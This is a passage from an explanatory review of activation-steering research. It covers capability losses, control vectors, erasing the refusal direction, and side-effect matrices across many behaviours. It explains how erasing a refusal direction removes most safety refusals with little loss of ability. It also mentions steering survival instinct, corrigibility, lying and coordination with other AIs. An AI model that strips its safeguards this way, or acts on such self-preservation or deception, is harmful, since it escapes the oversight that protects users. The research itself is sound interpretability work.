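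Even when an effect depends on using the right direction, it may not be the effect the vector was meant to have. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models and scored each in two ways. The anti-sycophancy vector raised the score for the correct answer in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of the four when the user was right. The vector had apparently made the models more inclined to contradict users, whether the users were right or wrong.

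### How far steering can go before ability suffers

Luo and colleagues didn't measure general ability, but Raj did in a larger study of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Raj steered seven behaviours up and down in each model, for a total of 56 cases. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for short-term rewards and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems.

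For each case, Raj first picked the layer where steering changed the behaviour most. He then looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three protected benchmarks within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). To be cautious, he required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to stay within the budget on all three. He then froze the settings and tested them on fresh questions.

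The effects on behaviour held up well. Across the 109 different settings that used any steering, the average gain was 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones, where a gain is an increase in the probability of the intended answer out of two. The limits on capability loss held up less well:

| Loss budget | Cases where some steering fitted the budget | Still met both requirements on new questions |
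|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from the ability tests. But the 15 settings that failed those tests may not all have lowered ability by more than a point. Suppose steering turns 2% of answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, so ability is unchanged. With 1,500 questions, the confidence interval for the change still runs from about −1.0 to +1.0 points, which puts the setting on the edge of failing. Raj acknowledges this problem. It probably explains much of the increase in survival between the 1-point and 3-point budgets.

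Protecting some benchmarks also didn't prevent losses elsewhere. The 10-point average drop on GSM8K mentioned earlier occurred at the 3-point budget. Free-form answers revealed another kind of damage, which a multiple-choice test can't detect. Llama 3.1 didn't finish its answer within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when he steered it towards hallucination.

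Capability losses tended to be larger at higher doses. The rank correlation between relative dose and the rise in language-modelling loss (how badly the model predicts ordinary text) was 0.819 overall and ranged from 0.56 to 0.91 within individual models. The correlation between relative dose and the drop in GSM8K performance was 0.57 overall.

This pattern fits the view that the force of the push does the damage, but it also fits the other explanations. If refusal shares components with arithmetic, pushing harder on those components should also hurt arithmetic more. If the vector contains an impurity, doubling the vector's strength also doubles the impurity. A correlation with dose can't separate these explanations without a comparison of different kinds of vector at the same dose.

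### What the controls were for

Raj ran three groups of control vectors for each of the 109 settings: 20 random vectors of equal length, 20 shuffled-label vectors, and 20 random vectors scaled to the same off-target KL, measured on prompts about the other six behaviours. The scaling succeeded for about 95% of the last group.

The real vectors moved the behaviour by 12.4 points on average, and each kind of control moved it by less than half a point. Raj also found that a real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its own controls in about 96% of settings against vectors of equal length, 84% against vectors with equal off-target KL and 72% against shuffled-label vectors.

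The low figure for shuffled labels fits what Luo and colleagues found. If many shuffled vectors resemble the real one and as many resemble its opposite, their effects average out to almost nothing, even though individual vectors still do quite well. The near-zero averages could also come from Raj's scoring. He counted movement in the intended direction as a gain and included steering both up and down, so a disturbance that always moved answers the same way would count as a gain when steering in that direction and a loss when steering in the other.

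These controls work for their intended purpose, which is to test whether a steering vector's effect on the target behaviour is specific to its direction. They hold the disruption fixed and compare how much each vector changes the behaviour. When the steering vector changes it more, an equally strong push in a random direction wouldn't have produced the same change.

Controls measured only by their effect on behaviour can't establish whether the damage is also specific to the steering vector. Suppose a refusal vector and a random vector both have an off-target KL of 0.1, and the first raises refusals by 30 points while the second raises them by 1. The extra refusals are clearly specific to the refusal vector. But both vectors might lower GSM8K accuracy by 12 points, or only one of them might. Raj made more than 6,000 control interventions but reports only their effect on behaviour.

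Equal off-target KL doesn't by itself show that two vectors do the same damage, because KL doesn't measure output quality. One vector's KL might come from swapping synonyms and another's from changing digits in sums.

### The reverse design

To test whether the damage is specific to the refusal vector, researchers would have to compare the loss of ability at a fixed dose. They would first choose a dose at which the refusal vector works and does measurable harm. Then they would scale many random vectors, and some vectors for unrelated behaviours, to the same dose and run the same ability tests with each one.

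The table shows three possible outcomes, using invented numbers. Each number is the average loss on GSM8K, in percentage points, at the same off-target KL.

| Refusal vector | Vectors for unrelated behaviours | Random vectors | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | Any push this strong does the damage |
| 12 | 11 | 2 | Behaviour vectors do extra damage, but refusal is not special |
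| 12 | 3 | 2 | The damage is particular to this refusal vector |

If all the vectors lowered the arithmetic score by 12 points, refusal and arithmetic could still share machinery, but the loss wouldn't be evidence that they do. The middle row shows why it helps to include vectors for unrelated behaviours. Without them, someone could compare a refusal vector with random ones, find a gap of 10 points and wrongly attribute it to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues' philosophy feature was a rough control of this kind.

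The result in the bottom row would best support the idea of shared machinery, but an impurity in the refusal vector could still be causing the harm. The researchers would have to repeat the test with refusal vectors made from different examples and by different methods. If every vector lowered performance by about 12 points, an impurity would be a less likely explanation, though all the vectors could still contain the same one.

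Random vectors might also do more damage than the refusal vector when they are matched to it on off-target KL. In the earlier example with 10 sensitive directions, a random vector would have to be 6.4 times as long as the steering vector to change the predictions equally. A vector that long could do harm simply by pushing activations far outside their usual range. The experiment should therefore use both equal-length and equal-KL controls, since random vectors of equal length change the predictions too little and those of equal KL may be too long. If the refusal vector did more damage than the controls under both matches, the difference would be much harder to attribute to how the controls were scaled.

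The neutral prompts should also have little in common with the ability tests. If they include math problems, for example, matching on off-target KL partly equalises the damage that the experiment is supposed to compare.

Shuffled-label vectors would be poor controls here. Many of them resemble the refusal vector or its reverse, so they might do the same harm for the same reason, and damage specific to refusal would look general. They could still be useful in a plot like the one Luo and colleagues made of each control's effect on behaviour against its cosine with the real vector. At equal off-target KL, controls with a cosine near 0.3 had about 73% of the real vector's effect, and those near 0.9 had 97%. The same plot with GSM8K losses in place of sycophancy would show whether the damage grows as a control becomes more like the real vector or its reverse. If the plot is flat, the damage has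 little to do with what the vector represents.

The experiment would need more data than most steering studies collect. If steering changes whether the model is right on a fifth of the problems, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 5.6 points with 64 problems and 1.4 with 1,000. It would also need many control vectors, because a single one can be misleading. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), researchers steered the stories of OLMo, an open model, towards or away from a category of events labelled "social". One random direction, perpendicular to the real one, lowered the share of such events by 6.6 and 7.8 points at the two highest strengths. The real direction still had much larger effects, but a different random direction might have had a different effect, or none.

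Finally, the steering has to be applied where it can affect the ability test. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, found that MMLU accuracy didn't change at any strength when they steered only the last token. The model answers each question in a single step, so the vector was added only once per question. When they steered every token, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. This makes it more likely that the incoherent personas' MMLU scores also stayed stable because of where the vector was added. Comparing control vectors with last-token steering on a single-step test like this would show no damage from any of them.

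### The nearest existing evidence

No published study appears to have run the reverse design with matched doses. A few come close, and they don't agree.

In their comparison of steering methods, Yang and colleagues measured the side effects of ordinary difference-in-means vectors and of control vectors computed from shuffled labels. On the smaller Gemma model, the ordinary vectors lowered relevance by 0.27 points and fluency by 0.26 on a two-point scale, while the shuffled ones lowered them by 0.01 and 0.004. On the larger model, the ordinary vectors lowered relevance by 0.38 and fluency by 0.14, and the shuffled ones lowered them by 0.02 and 0.03.

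Taken at face value, this means the damage comes almost entirely from the real vectors. The strength settings were similar, at 0.8 and 1.0 on the smaller model and 1.2 and 1.4 on the larger. But Yang and colleagues do not show that the vectors matched in actual length or off-target KL. A control vector taken from the difference between two random groups of examples tends to be short, because most of what the groups contain cancels out. Unless the team rescaled it, the control may have been too short to have any effect.

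The ordinary vectors may also have encoded some incoherence. To make the positive examples, a language model had to work a given concept into its answers, even where it didn't fit. For the negative examples, it only had to leave the concept out, which rarely makes an answer worse. The positive examples were therefore probably less coherent on average, and taking the difference in means would carry that incoherence into the vectors. So even with a proper match, a gap between real and shuffled vectors could support the third explanation as easily as the first.

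*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence. The researchers steered four models towards one task at a time, using either learned or random directions, and measured how accuracy changed on 11 tasks, including translation, programming and summarising. When the target was solving GSM8K problems step by step, the learned directions did less damage than the random ones. The average effect of the learned directions across the 11 tasks ranged from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 6.6, depending on the model. When the target was recognising toxic requests or complying with harmful ones, learned directions did more damage in some models and random directions did more in others.

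This experiment didn't hold steering strength constant either. The method learns a rule that sets the strength for each context, and it learned a new rule for each direction. A random direction may have needed much stronger steering to have any effect.

The learned rule also made the random directions much more effective. On Qwen2.5-7B, their average accuracy on the target tasks was 72% with the learned rule and 32% with a fixed strength. Learned directions reached 86% and 65%. A random direction is therefore a weak control once the strength can vary with context, because the rule for when and how strongly to steer can carry much of the information about the task.

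Bhandari and Wade used a third design, which keeps the effect on behaviour fixed and compares the loss of ability. They tested whether steering reduces ability more when a model's weights are compressed to save memory. For each version of a model, they found the steering strength that produced a set fraction of the largest possible change in sentiment, then measured GSM8K accuracy at that strength. Across three models, the drop in accuracy with 8-bit weights differed from the drop at full precision by only about 1 point, which could be chance.

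This design is good for choosing between two vectors that both produce the behaviour, since a developer wants the one that does less damage to capabilities. It can't use random vectors as controls, because most of them don't produce the behaviour at any strength. It also tends to leave out the severe losses that need explaining. Bhandari and Wade, for example, accepted only settings at which the full-precision model lost less than 10 points on GSM8K.

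## Whether erasing a direction costs as much as adding it

Most of the evidence so far comes from pushing a model along a direction and looking for damage. Erasing the direction tests more directly whether an ability depends on it. If a model needs its refusal direction for arithmetic, erasing that direction should make its arithmetic worse.

Suppose a math question produces an activation of length 100, with a component of 2 along the refusal direction, and the steering vector has length 20. Adding the vector raises the component from 2 to 22, a change equal to 20% of the activation's length. Erasing the direction lowers the component from 2 to 0, a change of only 2%. A harmful request might start with a component of 22, and erasure would remove all of it. So erasure makes large changes only where the direction was already strongly active, while addition makes the same large change on every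 input.

For small changes, off-target KL grows roughly with the square of the change's size, so the addition would produce about 100 times as much off-target KL as the erasure at a single layer.

Math questions normally produce only a weak refusal signal. Erasing the refusal direction tests whether the model needs that signal to do arithmetic, while adding the direction tests whether the model can still do arithmetic when the signal is strong. If an ability fails only when the direction is added, the added signal interferes with it, but there is no sign that the ability depends on the direction.

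Erasure can also do damage unrelated to dependence, because zero isn't always a normal value for the component. If the component averages 15 on ordinary text, setting it to 0 moves every activation far from its usual value. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) therefore includes a variant of erasure that sets the component to its average on examples without the behaviour. If that average is also 15, a question with a component of 17 would move to 15 instead of 0.

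### Thirteen chat models after erasure

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction from 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and compared their benchmark scores before and after. The table shows the change in percentage points for the largest model in each of five families and for the smaller Qwen 7B.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
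| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 7B | −2.0 | +0.3 | −6.3 | −3.7 |

Apart from TruthfulQA, most of the changes were small and some were gains. Across all 13 models and two further common-sense tests, the average loss was below 1%, and only two models had losses that couldn't easily be due to chance. Yi 34B lost a little over a point on MMLU and on one of the common-sense tests. Qwen 7B lost 2 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K.

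The Qwen 7B result is the best sign in this data that arithmetic depends on the refusal direction. But the other three Qwen models changed by at most 1 point on GSM8K, so this dependence doesn't seem to hold across the family. Either Qwen 7B uses some of the same components for arithmetic and refusal while the other three don't, or the direction extracted from it included more that was unrelated to refusal.

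Arditi and colleagues also subtracted the refusal vector from every token, which reduced refusal about as much as erasure did. Comparing these two interventions is unusually fair because they use the same direction and have about the same effect on refusal. Comparing erasure with O'Brien and colleagues' amplified refusal feature would be less fair, since amplifying and suppressing a behaviour can do different amounts of damage, as they did with persona traits.

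Subtraction harmed the models' predictions far more than erasure did. On average, erasure raised perplexity on general web text by about 0.4%, while subtraction raised it by 17%. On answers the unmodified models had written, the increases were 2% and 37%. In the worked example, subtraction moves a harmful request from 22 to 2, where harmless text normally lies, but it also moves harmless text from 2 to −18, far outside the usual range. Arditi and colleagues attribute the difference to this shift in harmless text and call erasure "more surgical".

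The gap didn't appear on every kind of text. On a set of reference answers to everyday instructions, subtraction left the prediction loss unchanged or slightly lower in four of the five Llama models. But most of the damage from subtraction can't be a necessary result of losing refusal, because erasure reduced refusal just as much without that damage. It more likely came from subtraction shifting activations on harmless text and also subtracting anything else the vector contained.

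### Would erasure reveal a dependence?

Harmless erasure is evidence that a model doesn't need a direction only if erasing a direction it does need would cause detectable damage. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a simple check on a small model, Minerva-7B. Erasing the direction for the correct answer's token removed the correct answer on 99 of 116 prompts, while erasing a random direction removed it on 3. The model still built the right sentence and failed only at the name. This is an easy test because a token's direction affects that token's probability almost directly, but it shows that erasure can do specific damage when a model needs the direction.

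The effect of erasing a direction also depends on whether the model uses it for the target behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that makes models give up correct answers when a user objects. They computed it as the difference in means between cases where a model gave in and cases where it held firm on the same question. With this direction erased, Qwen2.5-7B replaced 13.0% of its correct answers with wrong ones, down from 17.8%. Erasure had no detectable effect in Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5-1.5B.

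If erasing the Llama direction left MMLU accuracy unchanged, that would not be evidence that giving in to users is separate from general knowledge, because the direction had no measurable role in giving in. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, about three quarters of the behaviour remained after erasure. The refusal direction is a much better test case, because erasing it had a large effect on refusal.

A harder problem is that models may hold backup copies of information. Suppose a model stores a quantity along two directions and its arithmetic uses whichever value is larger. If both values are 5, then

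erasing one copy: max(0, 5) = 5

adding 20 to one copy: max(25, 5) = 25

The arithmetic does use the direction, but only addition harms it.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found signs of such redundancy in Gemma-2-9B-IT. They prompted the model to be sycophantic in a warm, flattering or conflict-avoiding way, and extracted a small set of directions for each. Adding these directions to neutral runs reproduced 86% of the shift in behaviour for warmth, 98% for flattery and 40% for conflict avoidance. But erasing them from sycophantic runs hardly changed the model's predictions. After subtracting the effect of erasing random directions, the change was at most about 6% of the change from wiping out the whole layer.

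This experiment probably overstates how well a model can compensate. Jain and colleagues erased the directions at one layer and only at the last token, so later layers could recover the missing information from earlier tokens. Wiping out a whole layer also does so much damage that 6% of its effect may not be trivial. Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction at every layer and token, which makes it much harder for later layers to recover the information.

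Backups also don't fit the refusal results very well. Refusal did not survive the erasure, so it had no adequate backup. If arithmetic depends on the same direction, it must have a backup that refusal lacks, because the erasure left it unharmed. That is possible, but nobody has shown that such a backup exists.

### A direction chosen for doing little harm

For each candidate direction, Arditi and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without erasure on 32 harmless instructions, and they discarded any candidate with an average KL divergence of 0.1 or more. This filter may have removed the directions that refusal shares with general ability.

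One suitable direction is enough to show that a model can stop refusing without losing ability, but it doesn't show that most directions involved in refusal are as separate from ability as that one.

The filter was also fairly loose. It checked only the first token of each reply, so a direction could pass and still disrupt a calculation several steps later, which GSM8K could detect. The two chosen directions closest to the limit, in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B, had KL values of 0.091 and 0.092, but neither model lost as much as a point on MMLU or GSM8K. These directions might have done more damage if the filter had only just excluded seriously harmful ones. Qwen 7B, which lost the most, had a lower value of 0.069.

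Siu and colleagues ran their benchmark with and without the filter. When the target was refusal or hallucination, removing the filter often more than doubled the side effects. However, this result averages over methods that erase and methods that add, and the adding methods could also use larger coefficients without the filter. The result therefore confirms that selection matters but doesn't show how much worse erasure alone would become.

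### What the benchmarks could have missed

Raj found that multiple-choice tests can miss losses that show up on GSM8K. Arditi and colleagues did test on GSM8K, but they left out the chat template, following a public leaderboard. They had taken their refusal directions from activations at the template's tokens, so the component along the direction may have been unusually small on plain exam questions, and erasure may have had little to remove. Perplexity rose only slightly on the models' own answers, which is somewhat reassuring because those were replies to ordinary instructions.

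A better test would use questions that require ability and also have a large refusal component, such as harmless questions about virology or computer security. Both are subjects in MMLU, but an average over 57 subjects could hide a loss in two of them. Researchers could sort the questions by the size of the component that erasure removes and check whether accuracy falls more when it is larger.

Erasing the refusal direction may also weaken abilities closely related to refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts activate the same direction in base models, which haven't yet had the training that teaches chat models to refuse. The direction therefore predates refusal and may represent something like harm or danger. Erasing it could make a model worse at recognising danger, and a test of school math wouldn't detect that. In the tests by Siu and colleagues, suppressing refusal severely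 lowered moral judgement scores in Llama 3.1 8B but hardly affected them in Qwen2.5-7B.

TruthfulQA, whose questions are close to the topics that models refuse, is the clearest exception to the pattern of small losses. It was the only test on which all 13 models scored lower, with drops of 1.0 to 5.9 points. When given the TruthfulQA question of why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified Llama 3 8B answered that the government doesn't lie about this and that there is no conclusive evidence for alien ships. After erasure, the model still said there was no definitive proof, but it suggested reasons for a cover-up, such as avoiding panic.

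The model originally answered the question by correcting its premise, which isn't a refusal in the ordinary sense. The refusal direction may therefore also carry some of the model's readiness to contradict a user. Or the model may know as much as before but be less cautious about sensitive topics. Separate scores for each kind of question would help distinguish these explanations. A loss limited to conspiracy theories and stereotypes would suggest a change in caution, while one that also affected everyday misconceptions about food or weather would suggest something more like a loss of truthfulness.

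### Erasure and addition for other behaviours

Siu and colleagues compared two erasing methods with three adding methods on small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Whichever behaviour they targeted, scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2 points on average. These tests included GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Changes in social behaviour and moral judgement were larger.

They also divided each method's intended effect by its average side effect on everything else. For suppressing refusal, this ratio was between 4.6 and 9.7 for the erasing methods and below 1 for every adding method. The gap partly reflects additions that barely changed refusal, so it doesn't mean that adding did more damage.

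Erasure's advantage didn't extend to other behaviours. For reducing hallucination in Llama, one adding method had a ratio of 1.76, compared with about 0.3 for both erasing methods. For reducing social bias, an adding method did best on Gemma and Qwen. Erasure may suit refusal because the signal is strong on harmful requests and weak elsewhere. Hallucination has no such clear boundary, and removing one signal isn't enough to prevent it.

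There is less evidence on honesty. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that switching off 12 of a model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate at which the model hallucinates. In a separate experiment, steering the model away from lying raised its honesty rate from 20% to 60%, with little effect on general tasks. This suggests that honesty steering need not reduce general ability as much as it did in Llama-3.3-70B. But the experiment added a direction, so it doesn't show how erasing an honesty direction would affect general ability.

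### More than one refusal direction

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. SAE features showed a similar structure, with a core set shared by many kinds of refusal and others specific to a few.

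With a cosine of 0.5, erasing one direction leaves the other with √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 of its length. It is therefore unsurprising that the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety, such as incomplete or unanswerable questions, after the safety direction was erased.

The 2024 results therefore cover only safety refusals. Arditi and colleagues computed their direction from harmful and harmless instructions, and their benchmarks show that models can lose most of their safety refusals and keep most of their general ability. Directions for refusing questions that lack essential information may be harder to separate from ability, because detecting that information is missing probably requires some of the understanding needed to answer the question. This remains untested, because Joad and colleagues measured whether models refused and complied correctly,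 not how well they reasoned.

Adding the directions would have been a poor way to discover these differences. When Joad and colleagues steered along each of the 11 directions at high strength, nearly all of them made the models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals. Running GSM8K and similar tests after erasing each direction separately would show whether some kinds of refusal are more closely tied to general ability than others.

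## What shifts in tone and content reveal about links between behaviours

Steering can also change a model's tone and content without changing its test scores. A vector that makes answers shorter may also make the model stop giving examples, and one that reduces hallucination may change which political opinions the model agrees with. Both are cases of behavioural coupling, but their causes are harder to identify. Two behaviours may change together because they share a mechanism, because the steering vector mixes several features, or because of how researchers score the answers.

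### Measuring the side effects of steering 67 behaviours

Most studies check a few side effects researchers already suspect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed list of 67 behaviours and measures how steering each one affects all the others. The list covers general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety, with items such as asking clarifying questions, using analogies and detecting harmful intent. The paper tests Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

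A difference-in-means vector was computed for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts. A vector was kept only if it reliably moved its own behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. Behaviours without a working vector still counted as possible side effects of steering with the others.

The team then looked for the widest range of doses at which each vector still produced sound text, meaning little repetition and a perplexity at most 20% above normal. They steered at five doses across that range on 96 prompts, generating four answers per prompt at each dose. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the team fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour j as the dose of vector i increased. The average slope across prompts became one entry in a table they call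 the cross-effect matrix:

M_ij = average change in the score for j per unit dose of vector i

The total change in score is the slope multiplied by the width of the dose range. With a slope of 5 and doses from −0.02 to 0.02, the total is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points. This is the difference between steering fully away from a behaviour and steering fully towards it, so the change from the unsteered model is about half as large.

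After correcting for the thousands of comparisons, the team found significant side effects in 33% of pairs on Gemma-3-4B and in about half on the other two models. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards clearly explaining its policies raised its score for initiative (volunteering suggestions that the user didn't ask for) by 1.09 points. Steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected only 9.

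Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual dose. That control used only six cases and one random seed, and random directions often barely change a model's output anyway. But the team kept to doses at which the text stayed fluent, so a general breakdown is unlikely to explain the side effects.

### One pattern behind the largest effects

A single pattern, running from elaboration to terseness, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix on all three models. Vectors that increased initiative also tended to increase examples and step-by-step teaching, and to reduce punchy writing and the habit of answering only what the user asked. Other vectors did the reverse.

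A single pattern means that each entry in the matrix is roughly the product of two numbers:

M_ij ≈ a_i × b_j

Here a_i is how far vector i moves the model towards elaboration, and b_j is how much the score for behaviour j changes with elaboration. If the vector for analogies has a = 0.5 and initiative has b = 1.2, steering towards analogies should raise the initiative score by 0.6. This can happen without any particular connection between the two behaviours, because steering changes how much the model says, and that changes the score for every behaviour that takes up space in a response.

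The elaboration pattern explains the largest effects better than it explains typical ones. Between 43% and 50% of the significant effects came mostly from something else, and at least 80% kept the same sign when the team subtracted the pattern. On the Gemma models, most of the effect on core safety behaviours, such as strictness in refusing, also came from something else. On Qwen, elaboration accounted for about 60% of that effect.

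Elaboration may be an impurity in the vectors rather than a real link between behaviours. A prompt that calls for careful policy explanations probably also calls for a longer answer than one that discourages them, and a difference in means would capture both the explanations and the length. The more strongly a vector followed the pattern, the more it changed the length of answers, with a correlation of 0.93 or above. Researchers could test for the impurity by projecting an elaboration direction out of every vector and measuring the matrix again. Links that disappeared would have come from the impurity, provided the steered behaviours survived the projection.

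### Why similar vectors needn't have similar effects

The cosine between two steering vectors cannot alone predict how steering one behaviour will affect the other, because the cosine is the same in both directions while the effects of steering can differ. Ong and colleagues found that among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. These reversals were mostly robust, as at least 95% of the opposite-signed pairs showed the same signs in both halves when the team split the prompts in half at random.

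Elaboration alone could produce such a reversal. Suppose activations have two entries, elaboration and caveats. The vector for thoroughness is (1, 0), which adds elaboration. The vector for disclosing uncertainty is (−0.5, 1), which adds caveats but shortens the rest of the answer. The score for thoroughness equals the elaboration, and the score for disclosure equals the caveats plus 0.4 times the elaboration, because a longer answer has more room for doubts. Then

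steering towards thoroughness changes disclosure by 0 + 0.4 × 1 = +0.4

steering towards disclosure changes thoroughness by −0.5

The cosine between the two vectors is about −0.45, which wrongly predicts a decrease in both cases. Any similarity measure that gives the same answer in both directions must get one of the two signs wrong. If 18 to 26% of mutual pairs have opposite signs, such a measure could predict at most 87 to 91% of the signs across all mutual pairs.

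Cosine similarity predicts side effects much less well than this limit allows. When Ong and colleagues tested it on behaviours they had left out of the fitting, ordinary cosine similarity explained 6% of the variation in effects on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen. The best of several variants explained 23%. It used "whitening", which rescales the space to give less weight to directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot. Whitening helped on the Gemma models but not on Qwen, so a developer would have to measure the side effects first to know which version to use.

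Asymmetry explains only part of this failure. The team split each matrix into a part that is the same in both directions and a part that reverses sign. The part that stays the same made up roughly 60% of the total squared size, so a better similarity measure could in principle explain much more than 23%. Cosine similarity probably falls short mainly because it doesn't reflect what later layers do with the vectors. Two vectors at right angles where they enter the model may still have the same effect on its output. This fits Raj's finding that cosine similarity only weakly predicted which way other behaviours would move.

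The cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction was no better as a safety check. It did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models, so a steering vector at right angles to the refusal direction may still change how often a model refuses.

### Forecasting side effects from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict side effects without steering the model at all. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model and used them to learn two things. One was a linear map W, which predicts the activation four or five layers after the steering point from the activation at that point. The other was a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour, which estimates the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast is

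effect of vector i on behaviour j ≈ (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

The map carries the vector forward to the later layer, where the probe estimates how the score will change. Because the method uses a vector for the behaviour it steers and a probe for the behaviour it measures, the forecast can change when the two behaviours swap roles. In the thoroughness example, if W leaves the vectors unchanged, a disclosure probe of (0.4, 1) and a thoroughness probe of (1, 0) give the correct effects of +0.4 and −0.5.

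In the tenth of cases where the method predicted the largest effects, it got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Ordinary cosine similarity got 66 to 75% right on the same test, and the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. The new method had a clearer advantage at ranking the side effects of an unfamiliar vector, where its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The new method also works for behaviours that have no steering vector.

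The forecasts were worse at predicting the size of an effect, which depended mainly on the behaviour affected. The affected behaviour alone explained 34 to 49% of the variation in size, compared with 5 to 15% for the steered behaviour alone. Some behaviours apparently respond to nearly every vector, so a large side effect on one of them is weak evidence of a special link with the steered behaviour.

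The map and the probes come entirely from unsteered text, yet they partly predict the side effects of steering. This suggests that some side effects involve representations the model also uses normally. If all of them came from pushing activations outside their normal range, unsteered text should be little help in predicting them. But this doesn't show which components the behaviours need. The probes learned to predict the judge's scores, so a probe for initiative may detect elaboration, or anything else that tends to raise those scores.

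### Could the judge be creating the links?

A judge biased towards long answers might give them high scores for thoroughness, initiative and teaching. Steering that changed only one behaviour would then seem to change many. Ong and colleagues ran several checks for this.

The team first tested a model in which every vector affects scores only by making answers longer or shorter. It accounted for 11 to 19% of the variation in the matrix. When the team adjusted each score for answer length, the main pattern remained and accounted for 71 to 76% of the remaining variation. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern, although a judge could still favour an elaborate style in answers of equal length.

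The same judge also scored unsteered answers. If the judge were treating many of the behaviours as the same thing, those scores should move together too. But the strongest pattern in them accounted for only 9 to 10% of their variation.

This is reassuring, but 64% and 10% aren't directly comparable. The matrix averages each effect over many answers, which removes noise and makes a common pattern stand out, while the unsteered figures come from individual answers. The team also put the unsteered scores on a common scale, but not the effects behind the 64%. A large gap remains when both are on a common scale, with about 5 effective dimensions in the matrix and 29 to 32 in the unsteered scores. Unsteered answers may also vary too little in elaboration to reveal the judge's bias.

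The opposite-signed pairs are further evidence against the simplest kind of bias, in which the judge can't tell thoroughness from disclosing uncertainty. Such a judge would raise or lower both scores together, whichever behaviour the team steered. But a judge that gave longer answers too much credit for disclosure could still produce the reversal in the worked example.

One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from drafts by a language model. The ratings met the team's standard for agreement with the judge on only four behaviours, including empathy and detecting harmful intent. A second language model agreed very closely with the judge, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the two models may share a bias.

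Other ways of scoring text can therefore help. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of news summaries, and scored each property with word lists and small classifiers trained for it. They found almost no links. Steering the topic didn't meaningfully change sentiment or readability, and steering either of those didn't affect the other properties. The other properties changed only at steering strengths above about 2, where the summaries became repetitive and less faithful to the article. A link that appears only when the text degrades probably reflects the damage rather than a relationship between the behaviours.

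Toxicity was the exception. Steering towards it made summaries more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment didn't make them toxic. This is probably because insults are nearly always negative, while a sad or critical summary needn't insult anyone. Braun and colleagues saw the same thing when they asked for toxic language in the prompt instead of steering, so this link seems to come from what the two properties mean and how the classifiers score them, rather than from steering itself.

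The summaries contradict the larger study less than it may seem. The researchers asked for three sentences and stopped the model after 150 tokens, which left little room for elaboration. Topic, sentiment and readability are also less closely related than behaviours such as initiative and giving examples. And the larger study could detect effects of about 0.1 points on its four-point scale, some of which might not stand out in a plot of average scores. Still, the results show that steering doesn't always cause coupling, and that how much coupling researchers find depends heavily on which behaviours they choose and how they score them.

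### Links that change with the model and the method

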